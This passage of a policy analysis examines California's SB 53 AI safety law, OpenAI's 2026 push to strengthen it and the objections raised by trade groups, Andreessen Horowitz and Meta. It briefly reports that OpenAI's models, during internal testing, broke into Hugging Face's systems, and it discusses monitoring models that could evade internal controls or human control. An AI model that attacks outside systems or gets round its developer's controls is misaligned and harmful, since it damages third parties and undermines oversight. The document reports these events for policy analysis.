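OpenAI asked for such an update on 21 August. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, its global affairs team called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". The team said developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also said developers should strengthen security throughout a model's development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

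The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) called OpenAI the first major lab to seek changes to the law, although Anthropic had already listed improvements it wanted before the bill passed. Eighteen days before OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

The press disagreed about how much OpenAI's position had changed. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. OpenAI, in turn, overstated its support. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that the company "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it had asked for a way around the state's requirements while the bill was before the Legislature. Calvin found the claim of support "a little funny", and The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not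 support the bill until after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI's requests might not have closed the gap that the hack exposed, because monitoring would help a company notice an attack, but the company would not necessarily have to tell the state. In September, Lehane added that developers should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems or confidential information their models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed. This would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know at first who had attacked it. Lehane supported federal rules for wider reporting of serious incidents and said OpenAI was still working out what they should cover.

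Arnold and Llerena would go further by requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm, and by letting regulators demand more details. They argue that officials often cannot know whether an incident shows greater risk until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

OpenAI asked for its changes in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that the request might be too late, according to The Next Web. In November, the Carnegie review of SB 53 still called the reporting gap a problem.

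Lehane also endorsed four other California bills on 9 September, all of which became law:

| Bill | What it does | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | Newsom signed it on 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Sets standards for AI auditors and creates a state register of them by 2029 | Newsom signed it on 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots that minors use | Became law on 10 September |
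| AB 1864 | Requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards | Became law on 30 September |

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the signing of the first two bills, and CalMatters' database records the dates for SB 1119 and AB 1864. Lehane endorsed all four bills together after the Legislature had passed them, so the endorsement could influence only Newsom's decision. Newsom signed the two audit bills the same day.

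Even so, OpenAI's support for the bills set it apart from some of the industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared California would create a separate auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025. Lehane still preferred a federal system of independent assessment, but now thought California could help build one while Congress failed to act.

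Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism". States would adopt similar safeguards, which would become a national standard in practice, and Congress could later make them federal law. Calvin replied that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

OpenAI wanted a single set of national rules in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, it hoped to achieve this by having California defer to voluntary federal agreements and the EU code. By September 2026, it wanted binding federal requirements and saw state laws as a way to get them.

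### A response to evidence, or self-interest?

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because its models had recently become much more capable. The timing supports this explanation, as does OpenAI's request for rules on training, testing and internal security, the areas where its own precautions had failed. Before any law required it to, the company also expanded its monitoring and paused some work on Astra, a new model with advanced hacking abilities, until it had better security. Calvin, though critical of OpenAI, welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release, an idea still new to many policymakers.

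Others saw a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, who said that expensive monitoring rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the rules might also be necessary for safety.

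The argument about start-ups depends on extending the rules to smaller companies, as Kimura acknowledged. SB 53's main duties fall only on the largest developers, and Lehane wanted federal safety requirements to cover just a handful of leading laboratories. A stronger version of the argument concerns OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it had a reason to want a law that imposed the same burden on its competitors. Anthropic had made much the same case for SB 53 a year earlier, and it is a legitimate reason to regulate if the safeguards work.

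OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after its models attacked another company and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Although OpenAI had asked for stricter rules, Bonta sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's change of tone. In a Guardian article quoted by The Next Web, he wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible AI race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". Less than a year earlier, some of those now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also backed a political fund that campaigned against what it considered excessive AI regulation.

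The hack best explains why OpenAI changed its position when it did. Self-interest may help explain why its proposals would not require that the state be told about every such attack. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI came forward, but the next company breached might not, and under OpenAI's proposals California might never hear about it.

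## What did the trade associations, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta object to?

The trade associations mostly objected to particular provisions of SB 53, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did not want states to regulate AI development at all. Meta took no public position on the bill, but it paid for a campaign to elect California politicians friendly to the industry.

### The joint letter

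The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet sent Wiener a joint letter after his amendments of 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed long extracts from it. The three associations thanked Wiener for his changes but raised five objections.

Their best argument was that SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although a small company can also build a dangerous model. The associations quoted the Working Group's report, which called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Wiener had presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the Working Group's advice, but the revenue threshold departed from it. The Working Group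 also feared that such thresholds would catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids that problem because it covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The associations overstated the gap, however. They wrote that the bill covered powerful models only if a large company had developed them, but the 5 September text also required smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts and report incidents. It exempted them from having to write and follow a safety framework. Closing that gap would have meant regulating more companies, and Wiener had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to satisfy opponents.

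The associations also wanted Wiener to say that a developer has no obligations for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. This matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. SB 53 partly addresses this by excluding harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But developers must report incidents involving their own frontier models, and the bill did not say whether a version altered by someone else still counts as their own. A clearer rule would have helped, but a complete exemption would have gone too far, since a company that releases its weights knows that other people can remove the safeguards.

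The associations' third objection was that criminals or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries that large developers send to OES. They also thought a report every three months was unnecessary. The bill lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. It also exempts the summaries from California's public records law and requires OES to restrict access to staff who need them. A state agency could still be hacked, so the worry was reasonable. But the associations were wrong to claim that the Working Group had warned against this level of disclosure, since SB 53 requires only confidential summaries. In the passage they quoted, the Working Group recommends care with specific details of vulnerabilities and says that developers can safely publish general information about risks.

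They also objected to explaining redactions in published documents, and preferred a law that didn't require companies to include confidential information at all. Under such a law, readers couldn't tell that a company had left something out. But the bill requires a developer to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

The associations complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They argued that AI workers were already protected by California's general whistleblower law, its rules on unsafe workplaces and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the workplace rules cover danger to workers, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers financial fraud. The associations acknowledged that the general law covers only reports of illegal conduct, so it would not protect an employee who warned of a serious but lawful danger.

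The last objection was to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". That figure is the maximum, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The associations also wanted more time to investigate incidents than the 15-day deadline allowed, but a first report needs only a short description and the developer can amend it later. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

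They had a stronger case for requesting 60 days to correct mistakes. Wiener had just removed the bill's 30-day grace period for minor first violations. A grace period makes sense when a company publishes a document late, but it would be a bad rule for incidents because a company could hide one until someone found out, then report it without penalty.

### Requests for a veto

Some associations wanted Governor Newsom to veto the bill. On 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to ask him to veto SB 53 and four other bills if they reached his desk in their current form. It warned that signing any of them would probably lower California's place in the association's ranking of innovation-friendly states.

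The association argued that a technology of such national importance should be a federal matter. In SB 53 itself, it objected mainly to the requirement for independent audits, which it said would be unworkable and drive innovation out of California. In the same letter, it opposed audits in a healthcare bill because the auditing industry was immature and had no agreed standards. Wiener removed the audit requirement from SB 53 three weeks after the letter, but the association remained listed as an opponent.

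It also criticised SB 53 for measuring computing power by its cost, a test that was no longer in the bill. The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, made the same mistake in the letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted. The group preferred a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it. Such a threshold would measure danger better but would be harder to apply, because a developer can estimate computing power before training but has to test a model to learn its abilities.

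The Chamber of Progress also had objections that did not depend on the old threshold. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, especially the part about models evading human control, and feared that the state would investigate companies over what a model might do. The enacted definition is fairly precise about the amount of harm but does not specify what counts as evading control, which leaves some uncertainty about what companies must assess. However, SB 53 does not penalise a company merely for building a risky model. The group's claim that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario" was wrong, since the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks.

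CCIA and the Chamber of Progress called on Newsom to veto the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law*. CCIA had taken a softer position in the joint letter, which asked for amendments. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about the cumulative effect of that law and AB 853, a law on identifying AI-generated content. It did not name any provision of SB 53 that it wanted to change.

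### Andreessen Horowitz's case against state rules

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, thinks Congress should set the rules for developing AI and states should punish harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out this position for the firm on 2 September in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They discussed New York's AI safety bill, a Colorado law and AB 1018, a California bill that would have made developers check their systems for discriminatory effects. They did not mention SB 53.

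Perault and Ramaswamy argued that laws about technology quickly become outdated, citing a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a way for parents to give consent. They also doubted that safety protocols and disclosures make anyone safer, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product. This criticism has some force against SB 53, which sets no minimum safeguards.

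But laws about use do little about harm that occurs before a product has users. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI was testing them internally and no customer had misused them. Punishing the user is also a poor remedy for an attack that has already killed many people.

The firm's other main argument was that state laws hurt start-ups, which may not have a lawyer on staff. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law was enacted, and large companies' by less than 5%. That law is a poor guide to SB 53, because SB 53 has no requirements for a start-up that has never trained a frontier model.

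A developer that has trained a frontier model but has revenue below $500 million has only the law's lighter duties. It can publish all the required basic facts in an ordinary system card. Wiener's office told the Senate that companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train models of this size. A start-up with that much money can afford to publish a few facts and report serious incidents.

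Andreessen Horowitz partly accepted this. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said after the signing that SB 53 "includes some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups, Tech Policy Press reported.

The firm had more reason to worry about the combined effect of many state laws. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work from one state to the next. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

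### Does the Constitution limit laws like SB 53?

Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that some state AI laws might be unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It has three parts:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.
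- A state may not directly regulate business that takes place entirely outside its borders, although judges disagree about how far this rule still applies.
- A state may not burden interstate trade in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this test Pike balancing, after a 1970 Supreme Court case.

Andreessen Horowitz relied mainly on the third part. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that a developer in Washington State could fall under New York's rules because another company had used its model in New York. The developer of an open model cannot prevent this. They added that many AI products are free, so companies could not recover compliance costs by raising prices.

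The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. California produces almost no pork, so nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concluded that the decision generally narrowed the doctrine. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Taming Dormant Commerce Clause* went further, arguing that courts should hesitate to use the balancing test unless a law burdens interstate transport or seems designed to favour local firms, neither of which is true of SB 53.

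Perault and Ramaswamy replied that pork producers had choices AI developers lack. A farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard, or stop selling there. The R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* similarly argued that AI affects interstate trade much more than older technologies did. The law is less settled than the result in *Ross* suggests, because six of the nine justices wanted to keep the balancing test.

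Andreessen Horowitz later asked three appellate lawyers about SB 53 and other AI laws, and published the discussion as *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. One of them, William Jay, was concerned about laws that require a developer to file disclosures before releasing a model anywhere. Jay acknowledged that the burden might not seem very large, but called it "the camel's nose into the tent". Allon Kedem said courts could avoid the problem by interpreting a law to cover only models sold or used within the state. Paul Mezzina said that, after *Ross*, practical effects in other states are not enough to invalidate a law.

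On these arguments, a challenge to SB 53 looks weak. A company can publish one set of documents for the whole country and does not have to make a separate model for California. The companies affected are also mostly local. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) counted five, all in the Bay Area. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, April 2026) acknowledged that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a law's costs against its benefits. This is a particular problem for challengers, who have to show that the costs are clearly excessive.

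A free speech challenge may be a more serious threat to SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy noted that a federal appeals court covering California had recently ruled against similar disclosure requirements for social media companies, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. The federal government may also go to court. Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation was targeting California's laws.

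### Did Meta and Google lobby against the bill?

Meta and Google criticised state regulation in general but did not register a position on SB 53. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) listed both, along with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, among the companies that had warned about state AI legislation. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

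News outlets differed on how much AI companies had opposed the bill before that. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reported that Meta and OpenAI did not publicly oppose it, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that Google took no public position. But most AI companies had at first opposed the bill, publicly or privately, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest companies had spent millions on a last attempt to stop it.

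These accounts can all be true, since a company can lobby in private and say nothing in public, but the evidence of private lobbying on SB 53 is thin. GovTech's article also gave the law's old $100 million threshold, so it is not reliable on the details. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, but they were also lobbying on AB 1064, a bill to protect children from chatbots, and the totals do not show how much, if any, went towards SB 53.

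Still, companies that took no public position on SB 53 were not necessarily neutral. The Markup's *Google wasn’t against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that Google took no public position on another California bill that year, but paid groups including CalChamber to influence it. CalChamber was one of the three associations behind the joint letter on SB 53. In New York, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their lobbying on bills such as the state's AI safety bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Both companies cared about this kind of law and probably tried to influence California's, directly or through associations, but nobody has shown what either asked for. Meta's praise is weak evidence that it had supported the bill, because the law had already passed and the company had nothing to gain by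 attacking it.

### Money for the next elections

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Meta launched a super PAC in California, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. Mui reported in *Meta gives $65M to two super PACs to elect California state candidates* that Meta was backing candidates from either party that it considered supportive of the technology industry. Meta also created a fund for other states, the American Technology Excellence Project.

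Andreessen Horowitz helped finance a separate group called Leading the Future. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, the group started with at least $100 million from donors including the firm, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, also named OpenAI as a backer, but its donor list includes the Brockmans and not the company.

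This money could make legislators more cautious about the next AI bill, especially those who expected a close election, though it could not change who voted on SB 53 in September 2025.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in 2026, but Meta, Google and the trade associations do not appear to have done the same. The associations may soon have to fight over compulsory audits again. According to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks of AI developers and wider incident reporting.
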